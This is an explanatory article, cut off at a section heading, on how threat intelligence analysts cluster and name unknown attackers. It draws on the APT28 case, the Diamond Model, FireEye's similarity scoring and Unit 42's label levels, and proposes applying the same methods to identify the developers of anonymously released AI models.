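# Tracking Unknown AI Developers with the Clustering and Naming Methods of Cyber Threat Intelligence

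## Tracking attackers whose identity is unknown

Cyber threat intelligence is the study of who breaks into computer systems, how they work and what they are after. Government agencies and commercial security firms practise it, and the firms' reports supply much of what the public knows. Its basic unit is the intrusion, which is one unauthorised entry into a computer system and the traces it leaves. Analysts usually start with a few intrusions that look alike rather than with a suspect. They put these in one file under a label and keep adding to it for years. Attribution, the judgement about who is responsible, comes late, if at all, and with a stated degree of confidence.

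APT28, which some security firms call Fancy Bear, is a useful case because so much of the record on it is public. Tracking began with malicious software (malware) whose source nobody could identify. In 2018 a US grand jury charged named officers of Russian military intelligence over break-ins that security firms had already attributed to the group.

### The history of APT28

Trend Micro's *Operation Pawn Storm* links the group to activity as early as 2004. Little was published about the group before 2014, according to Trend Micro's *Two Years of Pawn Storm* (2017), but security researchers knew more about it. Dark Reading's *Cyber Espionage Attacks Attributed to Russian Government* reported that the research firm iSight had been following the group for a year by October 2014. Google also had its own paper on the group by then.

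Each firm worked from its own telemetry, the data it collects from the systems it monitors and usually keeps to itself. The US firm FireEye had security devices on its clients' networks, and in late 2013 one of them caught the malware inside an Eastern European foreign ministry. Google had VirusTotal, a public site where people upload suspicious files. Mehta, Leonard and Huntley (2014), of Google's security team, used those uploads to describe two tools in a private paper of 5 September 2014. The attackers spread Sofacy, a light program, widely to get a foothold, and saved X-Agent, a heavier one, for targets worth the risk. Georgia accounted for 3.5% of the Sofacy uploads but 28.9% of the X-Agent uploads, so the team inferred that Georgia had at some point been a high priority. They called the group state-sponsored but did not name the state. The paper's title, "Peering into the Aquarium",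 was a hint. Motherboard's *A Glimpse Into How Much Google Knows About Russian Government Hackers* points out that "the Aquarium" is a nickname for the headquarters of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

Security firms then published their own names for the group, most of them within weeks of each other. Trend Micro published "Operation Pawn Storm" in October 2014. McWhorter (2014) announced FireEye's label, "APT28", in *APT28 Malware* on 27 October. Judging by the links collected in Positive Technologies' *Fancy Bear*, the Slovak firm ESET was writing about "Sednit" that autumn, and Microsoft about "STRONTIUM" in November 2015. CrowdStrike (2015) used "Fancy Bear" in a press release of 10 February, though it may have used the name earlier.

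These labels referred to different kinds of things. Trend Micro first used "Pawn Storm" for an operation and later for the people running it. MITRE's *APT28* (2017, last revised May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers, notes that writers have used "Sednit" and "Sofacy" both for the group and for its malware. "Bear" includes a conclusion about the attacker, because the second word of a CrowdStrike name gives the attacker's country or motive, as CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* explains. "APT28" implies much less. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the trade's term for a skilled intruder who stays for months or years, and 28 is a number in a series.

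The security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had made that series public on 19 February 2013 with its report *APT1*. The report described one group's thefts from 141 organisations since 2006 and traced its connections to four networks in Shanghai, two of which served the district where Unit 61398 of the Chinese army has its base. Mandiant concluded that the group was the unit, though three years earlier it had held that nobody could determine how far the Chinese government was involved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Intelligence*, some in the field regard *APT1* as the first report to publicly call out an espionage group. In the same article, a Mandiant adviser says the commercial trade in threat intelligence began with the report, a claim that favours his employer. The practice of naming groups did spread, and every vendor with an intelligence team now has its own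 naming scheme.

### What FireEye claimed in 2014

FireEye's *APT28*, the full report behind the October announcement, did not go as far as Mandiant had. Much of its evidence consisted of indicators, which are concrete traces such as a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents), a domain or an IP address. One indicator was a domain that imitated the Polish government's, with "q0v" in place of "gov". Other evidence concerned the group's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning the way it habitually works. The group sent emails with bait tailored to the recipient, a technique called spearphishing. It also built versions of its malware for particular victims, including one that smuggled data out through the Georgian interior ministry's own mail server.

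Three kinds of evidence suggested that the group had a Russian sponsor, meaning a government or organisation that directed or paid it. The group targeted Georgia, Eastern European governments and militaries, and bodies such as NATO, and showed no interest in stealing money or trade secrets. Of the 103 malware samples that carried language settings, 59 had Russian ones. The developers had compiled (turned into runnable programs) over 96% of 140 samples between Monday and Friday, and over 89% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in UTC+4, Moscow's time zone at the time.

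The language and time zone are weaker evidence than they seem. Tbilisi and Dubai also use UTC+4, and Mehta and colleagues warned that a developer can fake the language setting, although many forget it is there. Enterprise Times' *Bitdefender exposes Russian speaking hackers* (2015), discussing another firm's study of the same malware, cautioned that Russian-speaking programmers do not necessarily work for the Russian state. The targets are stronger evidence, as are the seven years of steady development that somebody must have paid for. FireEye judged that the sponsor was most likely "a government based in Moscow" but said it could not name an agency.

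FireEye was just as careful about what it attributed to the group. An antivirus report from 2004 described what looked like an early version of one of the group's tools, installed alongside a NATO-themed document. FireEye mentioned this case but did not attribute it to the group, because the group might have got the code from someone else and there was no evidence that the group had controlled the server involved.

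### From a label to named officers

The group's behaviour changed in spring 2015, when, according to SecureWorks' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports Active Measures*, the Russian government first ordered it to do something other than quiet spying. FireEye's *APT28* (2017) covers the incidents that followed, including the sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5Monde, the break-in at the German parliament, and thefts from the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the World Anti-Doping Agency. On 29 December 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report that FireEye took as confirming its view of who sponsored the group.

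Journalists made the first link to a particular unit in this record. Meduza's *Three days before Trump sits down with Putin, the U.S. Justice Department* (2018) reports that in October 2017 the website The Insider connected Georgy Roshka with the hacking of Emmanuel Macron's emails and found that he had served in the GRU's Unit 26165.

On 13 July 2018, a grand jury for the District of Columbia indicted twelve GRU officers over the 2016 thefts. *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018) gives ranks, job titles and the street addresses of two units. Netyksho commanded Unit 26165. Lukashev sent the spearphishing emails, Yermakov took part in hacking the DNC's mail server, and Morgachev ran the department that developed X-Agent. Unit 74455 helped publish the stolen material.

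Those officers are linked to APT28 mainly through the malware. X-Agent is the tool that FireEye had analysed in 2014 under the name CHOPSTICK. After the indictment, FireEye's John Hultquist said in SC Magazine's *Mueller indicts 12 Russian military intel officers for DNC hacks* that Unit 26165 looked a lot like APT28. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers* announced a second case, which placed five men in that unit, three of them defendants in the first. MITRE now attributes APT28 to Unit 26165.

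All of this information comes from criminal charges. The press release for the first case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, ends with a reminder that the defendants are presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise. But no security firm could have produced this kind of detail from malware alone.

### Four questions in one

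Identifying who is behind a set of events involves at least four questions: whether the events are linked, whether one actor is behind them, who that actor is, and who directs it. An analyst can have a good answer to one of these questions and no answer to the others.

Linking events produces an activity cluster, a set of events that analysts judge to belong together without any claim about who is behind them. Google's several hundred Sofacy samples, sorted by shared code, nearly formed one. A campaign is narrower, a series of intrusions with a common aim over a limited time. According to the grand jury, from March 2016 the officers targeted more than 300 people connected with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and two Democratic Party committees. These attacks formed one campaign, and the entry into the DNC's network on 18 April was one intrusion within it.

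Naming a group means claiming that a cluster is the work of one distinct actor, which is a stronger claim than saying the activity in it is related. It needs separate evidence, because related activity can come from more than one actor. In the DNC case, investigators found two breaches of the same network and attributed them to two different groups, APT28 and APT29. The theft and the later leaks were also plainly connected, but according to the grand jury they involved two GRU units. Mandiant describes a threat group as "ultimately defined by people and not by methodology". That definition is right but hard to apply, because the analyst cannot see the people.

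Analysts can identify the actor and the sponsor in either order. In 2014, FireEye had identified a probable government sponsor but not a unit. Analysts can also be more confident about one than the other. In an older profile, CrowdStrike said only that Fancy Bear's targets "may indicate affiliation" with the GRU. In its current profile, CrowdStrike attributes the group to the GRU with high confidence, and thinks with moderate confidence that the agency's 6th Directorate is the part that conducts such operations.

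### What a label is good for before the sponsor is known

In February 2015 FireEye noticed traffic leaving TV5Monde's network that matched CORESHELL, a tool it had analyzed in a report four months earlier. In April a group calling itself CyberCaliphate, supposedly supporters of Islamic State, defaced the broadcaster's websites and forced 11 channels off the air. FireEye then found that the registration details of CyberCaliphate's website overlapped with servers and domains it had already recorded under the label APT28. An analyst who knew only about the April attack would have investigated a jihadist group. FireEye could make the comparison because it had kept its old records under a stable label, and the method would have worked equally well if nobody had suspected the Russian government.

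Defenders can also act before anyone identifies the attacker. Google's paper named no government, but it gave readers detection rules because antivirus programs were catching only about a third of the samples. It also noted that X-Agent would run on Linux with minor changes. Two years later, a Linux version of X-Agent stayed on the DNC's network until about October 2016, after the security firm hired by the DNC had taken steps to shut the intruders out.

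Publishing the file can make it less useful for tracking attackers. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (McWhorter, 2013) announced the release of more than 3,000 indicators with the firm's APT1 report, and Mandiant acknowledged that publication would shorten their useful life. Attackers also read what is published about them. The grand jury alleges that on 31 May 2016 Yermakov searched for what the DNC's security firm had written about X-Agent.

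A label also gives analysts a place to collect evidence. FireEye kept its indicators and the links between them in a database so that an analyst could later see why a given event had been filed under a label. When the officers' names became known in 2018, analysts could compare them with years of dated observations. Malpedia, a public malware library, still lists new reports on the group from 2026.

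In *Threat Group Naming Schemes In Cyber Threat Intelligence*, BushidoToken reports that some researchers think a defender would do better to ask why an intruder went unnoticed for six months than to locate the building he works in. That seems right for a single company with a small security team. But it is a stronger argument against trying to identify an attacker's sponsor than against keeping clusters, because the team uses a cluster to decide which traces to look for. The main risk is that a name can suggest analysts know more about an attacker than they do. Check Point, another security vendor, notes that a name often describes a pattern of behaviour rather than a confirmed organisation.

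### AI models without a named developer

Something similar now happens with artificial intelligence, where the unknown party is a developer who has usually done nothing wrong. A model here is a program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a reply. Training on huge amounts of text sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Before the model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into whole words or fragments, which are also the units companies bill for. Two developers' tokenizers may split the same sentence differently.

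People get access to a model in two main ways. Through an API (application programming interface), a customer's software sends requests to machines that the provider controls and receives the answers, while the weights stay on those machines. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for others to download, run and modify. Developers also learn from each other's models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The new model can pick up the old one's phrasing, and occasionally gives the other company's name when a user asks who made it.

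An anonymous release makes a model available without naming its developer. A website may offer the model through an API under a code name, in which case the site's operator probably knows who supplied it but users do not. Or an account with no identifiable owner may upload the weights. A company might release a model anonymously to get opinions that aren't influenced by its brand, or to test the model before launch. Several companies did so between 2024 and 2026 and later claimed their models, which let outsiders check their earlier guesses about the developer, something rarely possible in espionage.

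The four questions apply to AI developers with little change. An analyst can ask whether two anonymous models share a lineage, whether one developer made both or a second developer distilled the first one's model, which company is responsible, and who owns or funds that company. FireEye faced the same doubt as in the second question over the 2004 sample, when it could not rule out that code had passed from one group to another. The working conditions differ more. An analyst can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, whereas an intrusion happens once. But FireEye had the attackers' actual files, while an analyst studying a model through an API sees only its answers, their timing and the amount billed.

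Analysts might be able to track repeated anonymous releases in the same way, grouping them under a neutral label as the work of one unidentified developer and adding evidence with each new model. This depends on whether a developer leaves the same marks on successive models, and on how many other developers leave those marks too.

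## Deciding whether two intrusions belong together

FireEye connected the TV5Monde attack with APT28 through a website's registration details. Some matches are weaker evidence. Two unrelated intrusions will usually have something in common, because many attackers send malicious attachments, run the same free password-stealing program and rent servers from the same hosting companies. The analyst has to judge whether two intrusions have more in common than chance would explain.

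To decide whether two intrusions belong together, an analyst records each one in a standard form, uses each trace to search for related activity, weighs the overlaps, and writes down why they are unlikely to be a coincidence. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a technical report for the US Department of Defense, sets out a method that covers most of these steps.

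### Recording an intrusion

The basic record in the Diamond Model is the event, a single step in an attack. In each event, an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (such as a server, domain or email account) against a victim. These four main features are the corners of the diamond. If someone emails malware to a ministry, the malware is the capability, the sending account is the infrastructure and the ministry is the victim. The adversary corner usually stays blank, at least at first, so the model suits attackers nobody has identified. The analyst also notes the time, the phase of the attack, its result, the direction of the traffic, the general method and the resources the attacker needed.

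Each entry has its own confidence value, on a scale the analyst chooses. An analyst can be certain of a file's hash but much less certain about the victim, because attackers sometimes break into one organisation just to use its computers to attack another. The blank entries also serve as a list of what to look for next.

Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that the attacker owns from infrastructure that belongs to somebody else, such as a hijacked computer or mail account. An overlap in attacker-owned infrastructure is stronger evidence that two intrusions belong together. Unrelated attackers can easily hijack the same badly protected server, but they are less likely to share one that either of them owns.

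### Searching outward from a trace

In pivoting, an analyst repeatedly combines a known trace with a source of data to find a new trace. In the standard example, a victim finds malware on its network. An analyst takes the program apart and finds the domain that it contacts for instructions. The domain leads to an IP address, and firewall logs show which other computers on the network have contacted that address. The registration record for the address may also contain a name.

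Caltagirone and colleagues describe an investigation in which a research team called Command Five started with the domains that a piece of malware contacted, looked up who had registered them, and found other domains with the same registrant. Some of these had played no part in the attack, so defenders could block them in advance. Others led to malware from attacks on different victims. Attackers often register domains under false names, but an analyst can still track an attacker who keeps using the same false name.

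Pivoting only produces candidates. An IP address may belong to a hosting company with thousands of customers, so an analyst who follows every such trace will soon connect unrelated intrusions.

### Linking by cause and by resemblance

The Diamond Model has two structures for linking events. An activity thread links them by cause, and an activity group links them by resemblance.

A thread lists the steps that one attacker took against one victim, in order, with an arrow wherever one step led to another. Arrows can also run between victims. In an example from Caltagirone and colleagues, an attacker emails malware to the network administrators of a company called Gadgets Inc., and one of them opens it. The attacker then routes web traffic through that administrator's computer, searches for "most important research ever" and finds Interesting Research Inc. The chief research officer there soon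 receives the same malware from the administrator's email account. The second attack grew out of the first, which is about the strongest link two intrusions can have.

Nobody knows how the attacker got the research officer's address. The analyst records as a hypothesis that it came from the administrator's contact list, until this can be checked against logs from the administrator's computer. Keeping guesses separate from facts lets a second analyst retrace the reasoning. The example also includes a break-in at a third company, but nothing connects it to the other two, so its adversary remains unknown.

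Causal evidence is hard to get when the victims are strangers to each other or the intrusions are years apart. The analyst then has to rely on resemblance, and Caltagirone and colleagues give six steps for forming activity groups:

1. State the question that the grouping should answer.
2. Choose the features to compare, and give each a weight.
3. Sort the existing events and threads into groups.
4. Add new events as they come in.
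5. Analyse the groups to answer the question.
6. Re-examine the groups from time to time and correct them.

An analyst starts with the question because it determines which features are relevant. Someone looking for intrusions by the same attacker might compare servers and working habits, while someone looking for malware by the same programmer would compare code.

In the worked example, an analyst has 17 events and threads and is looking for a common adversary. The analyst can group two threads only if both contain a certain three-step process and the analyst finds, with at least medium confidence, an event in each with the same IP address and malware hash. This produces three groups and leaves two events and one thread ungrouped. The analyst can leave them ungrouped, and can also decline to place a new event if the match is too weak.

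The three-step process in that rule is a behavioural feature. Another process in the report has four steps: a web search for network administrators, an email with a malicious attachment, a particular exploit (a way of taking advantage of a software flaw) and a certain kind of web request leaving the network. Such a sequence can match even after the attacker has replaced every server and file, but a sequence of common steps will match many attackers.

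Caltagirone and colleagues warn that badly chosen features let an unrelated event into a group, and that event's features then attract more unrelated events. They leave open how to choose the features and weights.

### Why rare overlaps count for more

A common solution comes from text search, where a rare word says more about a document than a frequent one. Suppose that a firm has N clusters on file and that n of them contain a certain feature. The feature's weight is then ln(N/n), the natural logarithm of N divided by n. For a firm with 1,000 clusters:

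- A tool seen in 400 clusters scores ln(1,000/400) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92.
- A digital certificate (a file that vouches for the identity of a website or program) seen in 2 clusters scores ln(1,000/2) = ln 500, or about 6.2.
- A feature seen in all 1,000 clusters scores ln 1, which is 0.

The certificate counts for almost seven times as much as the tool. It should count for more because only one pair of clusters shares it, while 79,800 pairs share the tool, and most of those presumably have no other connection.

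The logarithm lets analysts add weights together. The fraction n/N is the chance that a cluster picked at random has the feature. If features occur independently, the chance of finding several in one cluster is the product of their separate chances, and logarithms turn products into sums. Three tools that each appear in 400 clusters have a combined weight of about 2.7, and it would take seven such tools to outweigh the certificate.

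Features are often not independent, though. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) measured how often pairs of techniques occur in the same groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Spearphishing attachment" and "malicious file", meaning a file the victim has to open, scored 0.89. These describe much the same event, so an analyst who adds both weights counts one piece of evidence twice.

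The weight also depends on what the firm can see. A certificate found in two of its clusters might be in hundreds of another firm's. Different attackers can also share a rare feature because they bought from the same supplier or copied a published tool. The formula measures how unlikely an overlap would be by chance, so a high weight doesn't rule out these explanations. Similarly, an odd habit that two anonymous AI models share may come from training data that both developers used.

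For this reason, the written case for a link should list, besides a score, each shared feature, how many other clusters had it at the time, who else could have obtained it, and where the two intrusions differ. FireEye considered who else could have had the code when it declined to attribute the 2004 sample to APT28.

It also helps to check how many other groups the same evidence would fit. *Surfacing A Hydra* (Demboski, 2024) describes Operation Crimson Palace, an investigation in which the intruders' activity overlapped with that of six named groups or subgroups. The investigators assumed that China-aligned attackers share tools and reuse infrastructure, so the overlaps did little to favour one of the six over the others. They also looked at what time of day the intruders were active.

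### FireEye's similarity scores

Analysts can't compare every pair of clusters by hand once there are thousands of them, since 3,000 clusters make about 4.5 million pairs. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes how FireEye handled this when it had 50 named groups and thousands of clusters with provisional labels beginning with "UNC", for "uncategorized". FireEye treated each group or cluster as a document divided into topics such as malware, infrastructure and communication methods. Each topic listed terms, such as the name of a malware family, and how often analysts had recorded each one.

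A term's score within a topic was its share of the cluster's entries in that topic, multiplied by the logarithmic rarity weight. Suppose that 80% of the malware entries for cluster A refer to the tool found in 400 of 1,000 clusters, and 20% to a custom tool found in only 2. The common tool scores 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.73 and the custom tool scores 0.2 × 6.2 = 1.24, so the custom tool counts for more even though analysts recorded it a quarter as often.

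FireEye then compared clusters by cosine similarity. A cluster's scores on a topic form a list of numbers, like the coordinates of an arrow, and the cosine measures how closely two arrows align. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if the clusters share no terms. The calculation multiplies the two lists term by term, adds the results and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. If cluster B uses the common tool exactly as much as A does but has a different custom tool that is just as rare as A's, the rarity weights lower their similarity from 0.94 to 0.26.

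The cosine ignores the length of the arrows, so a cluster with a handful of entries can match a group that FireEye has documented for years. Berninger considers this one of the method's main uses. But a high score may rest on very little evidence, since if a cluster has only one malware entry, that entry alone determines the direction of its arrow for malware.

FireEye at first averaged the topic scores to get one overall figure. Its analysts objected that malware and methods should matter more than the location of servers or the victim's industry, but they could not find an objective way to set the weights. The firm decided to learn the weights from examples, but its analysts had compared only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Its data scientists therefore created thousands of artificial clusters by randomly sampling well-established groups. They labeled two clusters from the same group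 as similar and two from different groups as dissimilar, then used a regression model to find the topic weights that best separated the two kinds of pair.

This was a clever workaround, but the artificial pairs were probably easier to match than real ones. Two random samples from the same file will usually contain entries from the same years and investigations, whereas two real clusters that nobody has joined yet may come from different years, victims or stages of an attack. The method also assumes that FireEye had put the established groups together correctly. Berninger lists the measures the firm used to test the model but gives no results. He acknowledges that analysts entered data inconsistently, and that the model used the date when an analyst recorded something, not the date when the attacker did it.

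FireEye's tool searched for similar clusters, but only analysts could merge them. Davenport and Miller (2020), in *The Future Of Work Now*, interviewed Steven Stone, who ran the team that used the tool. Stone said that FireEye's experts had made every comparison by hand until 2018. They then chose almost 50 dimensions for describing a cluster, and the firm tested the tool against their earlier merge decisions. The tool could regularly compare thousands of clusters and show which were becoming more alike. The team would not use a system whose reasoning it could not follow.

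Testing a tool against experts' past decisions shows whether it agrees with them, but the experts may have been wrong. There was little else to test it against. As Berninger put it in the summary of a talk, the industry has no "universal answer key" for such questions.

FireEye began using the model in December 2018, and by the following March it had helped to find or justify dozens of merges. In one early case, FireEye had labelled an attacker's activity "suspected APT33", after a group that it believes works for the Iranian government. An update to *OVERRULED* (Ackerman, Cole and colleagues, 2018) reports that FireEye attributed the last of this activity to APT33 only on 16 May 2019, about five months after first describing it.

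### Grouping attack files automatically

In *ADAPT it!*, Saha, Blasco and colleagues (2024) tried to automate more of the work, starting from the attackers' files. They collected 6,134 programs, office documents, scripts and other files from 92 groups. Their system, ADAPT, looks for campaigns by comparing what the files contain and can do, such as their text, functions and any suspicious commands in documents. It looks for groups by searching for traces that could connect files of different types, including web and email addresses, Bitcoin addresses, file paths and server details. It discards any trace found in more than 75% of the files, which is a cruder way of favouring rare features.

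The correct label was reliably known for only 230 files, from 22 campaigns and 17 groups. Saha and colleagues used these files to measure precision (the share of files given a label that belonged under it) and recall (the share of files belonging under a label that were given it).

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting programs into campaigns | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Sorting documents into campaigns | 0.95 | 0.94 |
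| Sorting all files into groups | 0.92 | 0.89 |

These results are good, but the test was small and the scoring was lenient in one respect. Each cluster took the label of the majority of its files, so if ADAPT had split one group's files between two clusters, both could have received the right label and the split would not have lowered the score. ADAPT also found only 15 clusters for 17 groups, so at least two groups had no cluster of their own.

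ADAPT linked two fake cryptocurrency trading apps from separate campaigns by the North Korean group Lazarus, which shared a Bitcoin pattern, email addresses and a certificate issuer. It mistakenly linked files from Gamaredon, WizardSpider and APT29, three unrelated groups, because the files contained no server details and referred to the same standard Windows programs. Only 38% of the files in the full collection yielded any infrastructure details. ADAPT made similar mistakes with files created using widely available attack tools such as Cobalt Strike.

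The collection also contained 44 files that the researchers could not confidently assign to a group, and ADAPT assigned nine of them. In comments on VirusTotal, other people had named the same group as ADAPT for four of the nine and a different group for a fifth, though both groups were Chinese. For a sixth, the only public information about the attacker was that they worked for the Chinese state. Nobody had publicly attributed the remaining three.

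### How distinctive attackers' behaviour is

Files and addresses are easy to replace, so many researchers recommend tracking attackers by their behaviour, which is harder to change. This only works if groups behave differently. In their study of group profiles, Saha and colleagues tested this with two public sources, MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and Malpedia, which covers more groups in less detail. They counted a technique or piece of software as group-specific if the records linked it to only one group. They left out anything that ATT&CK classes as a tool, since other groups could easily adopt it.

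| What they compared | Source | Groups listed | Groups with any record | Groups with a group-specific record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | ATT&CK | 152 | 148 | 52 |
| Software | ATT&CK | 152 | 138 | 111 |
| Software | Malpedia | 800 | 220 | 192 |
| Techniques, software and exploited flaws | Both | 807 | 418 | 291 |

In ATT&CK, only 34% of groups have a technique that no other group uses, while 73% have unique software. In Malpedia, only 24% have unique software. Saha and colleagues combined all the data, including techniques and software flaws extracted from thousands of reports, and found that 64% of groups had nothing unique. They conclude that behaviour cannot replace indicators as a basis for attribution.

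Most of the 64% reflects missing records. Of the 516 groups with nothing unique, 389 have no recorded behaviour, and the other 127 share all their recorded behaviour with other groups. Among the groups in Malpedia with any software on record, 87% have a program that no other group is known to use. So the study is strong evidence that the public knows very little about most groups, but only weak evidence that attackers' software is alike.

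The finding about techniques is more solid, since nearly every group in ATT&CK has some on record and about two thirds still have none that are unique to them. The most common technique, getting a victim to open a malicious file, appears in 79 of the 152 profiles and would have a rarity weight of 0.65. Some techniques may also look unique only because the records are incomplete. ATT&CK links network denial of service, flooding a network with traffic until it fails, to APT28 alone, though many attackers do it. When the researchers added techniques from more reports, 69 groups had a unique technique in the Malpedia data, but only 68 did once they had combined it with ATT&CK, because the comparison now included more groups and some techniques that had looked unique turned out to be shared.

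Linking two intrusions does not, however, require evidence unique to one group. A program used by two of 807 groups is not group-specific, but it would still have a rarity weight of 6.0. A combination of common techniques can also be rare. For each pair of groups, Saha and colleagues divided the number of techniques both used by the number either used, and the average was only 0.07. They note that incomplete records may partly explain the low average, and they did not test whether particular combinations identify a group. They add that requiring more behaviours for a match leaves more attacks unmatched.

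A short list of techniques can also mislead. In their data, the groups TA459 and APT12 each have five recorded techniques and share three, for a score of 0.43, one of the highest in the study. But dozens of groups use each of those three techniques.

### What analysts say about linking by behaviour

Analysts can reply that they do not work from lists of techniques. For *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, each with at least five years' experience, recruited between November 2023 and April 2024. Thirteen described comparing a new incident with records of earlier ones. To work out which country an attack came from, 12 used addresses, domains and control servers. For the same purpose, seven looked at wording, such as an attacker's choice of password or comments in the code, and seven looked for reused tools. One said analysts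 should look beyond the malware, for example at what the bait in a phishing email says and whom it might target. The sample is small and mostly from the United States and Europe, and the researchers warn against treating the counts as typical of the profession.

Such analysts also have material that public catalogues lack. A firm that handled both incidents can compare the exact commands, the attackers' mistakes and the order of events, whereas ATT&CK might record only that both attackers used PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. A good analyst with private telemetry can therefore probably tell groups apart better than the catalogues suggest, but outsiders cannot check this without the same telemetry.

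A link can also be useful without being certain. Several of the people Saha and colleagues interviewed cared less about who the attacker was than about what the attacker would do next. If a response team uses a link to decide which traces to search for, a wrong guess wastes a few hours of work. A firm needs better evidence before it publicly claims that the same group was behind both attacks.

Not all practitioners trust behaviour, however. Saha and colleagues cite a ransomware study by Max van der Horst and colleagues, in which 15 specialists relied more on indicators such as domains than on techniques, which they considered too generic. But in the interviews, one practitioner said that IP addresses and domains are much less reliable for linking attacks than they were, and four described attackers who use programs already on the victim's computers instead of bringing their own. Another said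 that about ten Chinese groups had used malware from a single company, so even custom software can be shared by several groups.

If two clusters share only widespread behaviour, it is safer to keep them apart and note the resemblance in both files. Analysts can still merge them if they later find a rarer overlap. Separating two clusters after a mistaken merge is harder, because analysts may already have used the combined record to decide where later intrusions belong.

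## From provisional label to named group

Security firms first give a cluster of activity a neutral code, then replace it with a lasting name when they are confident that one actor is behind the activity. Firms differ in how much evidence they require for this. Unit 42, the threat research team of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, has published the fullest account of its procedure.

### Unit 42's three levels

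Unit 42 tracks activity at three levels: activity clusters, temporary threat groups and named actors. Cluster labels begin with CL, and temporary group labels begin with TGR. Both types of label then have a tag for the suspected motive (STA for state-sponsored, CRI for criminal, MIX for both, UNK for unknown) and a serial number, as in CL-STA-0001. Named actors get two-word names such as Stately Taurus, in which "Taurus" stands for China.

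A cluster usually needs at least two related events, though Unit 42 sometimes accepts one. Events can count as related if they share indicators or TTPs, hit the same organisation or industry, or happen within a short time of each other. In Unit 42's example, a financial institution receives a phishing email with a malicious attachment, a second institution reports an infection by a file with the same hash, and a blog post links that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. The analyst has to write down what the events share and why the overlap is more than coincidence, but doesn't have to know who is responsible or how the whole attack unfolded.

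These criteria are easy to meet. Two attacks on hospitals in the same month would qualify, even though criminals attack hospitals all the time, and only the written justification would prevent them from being clustered together. A mistake at this stage does limited harm as long as somebody checks the cluster again before promoting it.

A TGR label is a stronger claim. It means Unit 42 is confident that a single actor is behind the activity, even if it can't identify that actor. Before assigning one, analysts map the activity to the Diamond Model and examine particular commands, settings and custom tools rather than just general techniques. They also observe the activity for at least six months to reduce the risk of grouping unrelated, opportunistic attacks under one label.

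Unit 42 doesn't explain why it chose six months, but waiting gives analysts time to notice a wrong grouping. If a cluster mixes the work of two actors, their tools and targets will probably diverge. Unit 42 treats a drastic change in either as a reason to investigate before promoting the cluster, and gradual change as a sign that one actor is refining its methods.

An earlier description of the procedure, Unit 42's *It's All in the Name*, illustrates the step with attacks on American medical facilities. Several of the attacks use the same vulnerabilities, methods and control servers, but analysts can't tell the motive, so they open a cluster called CL-UNK-0042. They later find that it shares infrastructure and custom-made tools with another cluster, CL-STA-0073, and combine the two as TGR-STA-0051. A cluster can't skip this level to get a permanent name.

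Unit 42 wants high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources before it gives a group a permanent name. These sources include its own telemetry, trusted partners and corroborated public reporting. It also wants several pieces of evidence for each of the four corners of the Diamond Model. The adversary corner is presumably the hardest to fill, though attackers' mistakes, such as leaving a developer's handle in a file, can help.

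| Evidence | Activity cluster | Temporary group | Named actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Same malware family or technique | Particular commands, settings and custom tools | Methods that set the actor apart from others |
| Infrastructure | Shared addresses, domains or files | Registration patterns, unusual server set-ups | Consistent use over time, ideally by this group alone |
| Victims | Same industry or region | Shared technology or data that may explain the choice | Usual targets and a clear motive |
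| Timing | Events close together | Activity that coincides with outside events | Sustained activity over several campaigns |

Unit 42 must also know a group's motive before naming it, because the name includes a country or a type of activity. An actor whose motive is unclear would therefore stay at the second level, even if its methods were unmistakable.

### Rating each piece of evidence

Unit 42 uses the Admiralty System to give every piece of evidence two ratings. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. A reliable source gets an A and an unreliable one an E. Information that independent sources confirm gets a 1, and improbable information gets a 5. An F or a 6 means that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, so neither is the lowest rating.

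Routine evidence has default ratings. Unit 42's own telemetry starts at A, but an analyst can lower the rating if the attacker may have interfered with the logs. An IP address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and change hands quickly. The analyst can raise the rating if, for instance, the address is hardcoded in the malware and the team sees live traffic to it while responding to an incident.

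Evidence rated A2 counts for much more than evidence rated C3, but Unit 42 gives no formula for combining the ratings. Analysts weigh all the evidence and state one overall level of confidence in the standard wording of the US intelligence agencies. The ratings don't account for how rare an indicator is, which analysts assess separately.

After a major incident, investigators may learn enough about an unknown attacker for Unit 42 to promote the cluster in less than six months, provided the evidence covers several corners of the Diamond Model. If evidence stays scarce, Unit 42 waits longer. A small review board, drawn from several of the company's research teams, discusses each promotion and looks for anything the analysts have missed. The board is a useful check on one analyst's enthusiasm, but its members all work for the same company and presumably rely on much the same data.

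Unit 42's own example is an attribution that took ten years. In 2015 Unit 42 discovered Bookworm, a trojan (malware that poses as something harmless), and described a campaign that used it against the government of Thailand. In 2023 it assigned the 2015 activity to a cluster and linked it to Stately Taurus. It later noticed that some of the group's infrastructure overlapped with systems used by a variant of Bookworm. Analysts entered the indicators and TTPs in a scoresheet and gave a reason for each rating they had changed. In 2025 Unit 42 completed the link between the group and the malware.

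The case doesn't test the thresholds, however, because Unit 42 didn't have the framework in 2015 and applied it to the old activity later. It also added that activity to an already named group, which is a different decision from creating a new group.

### Provisional labels at Mandiant and Microsoft

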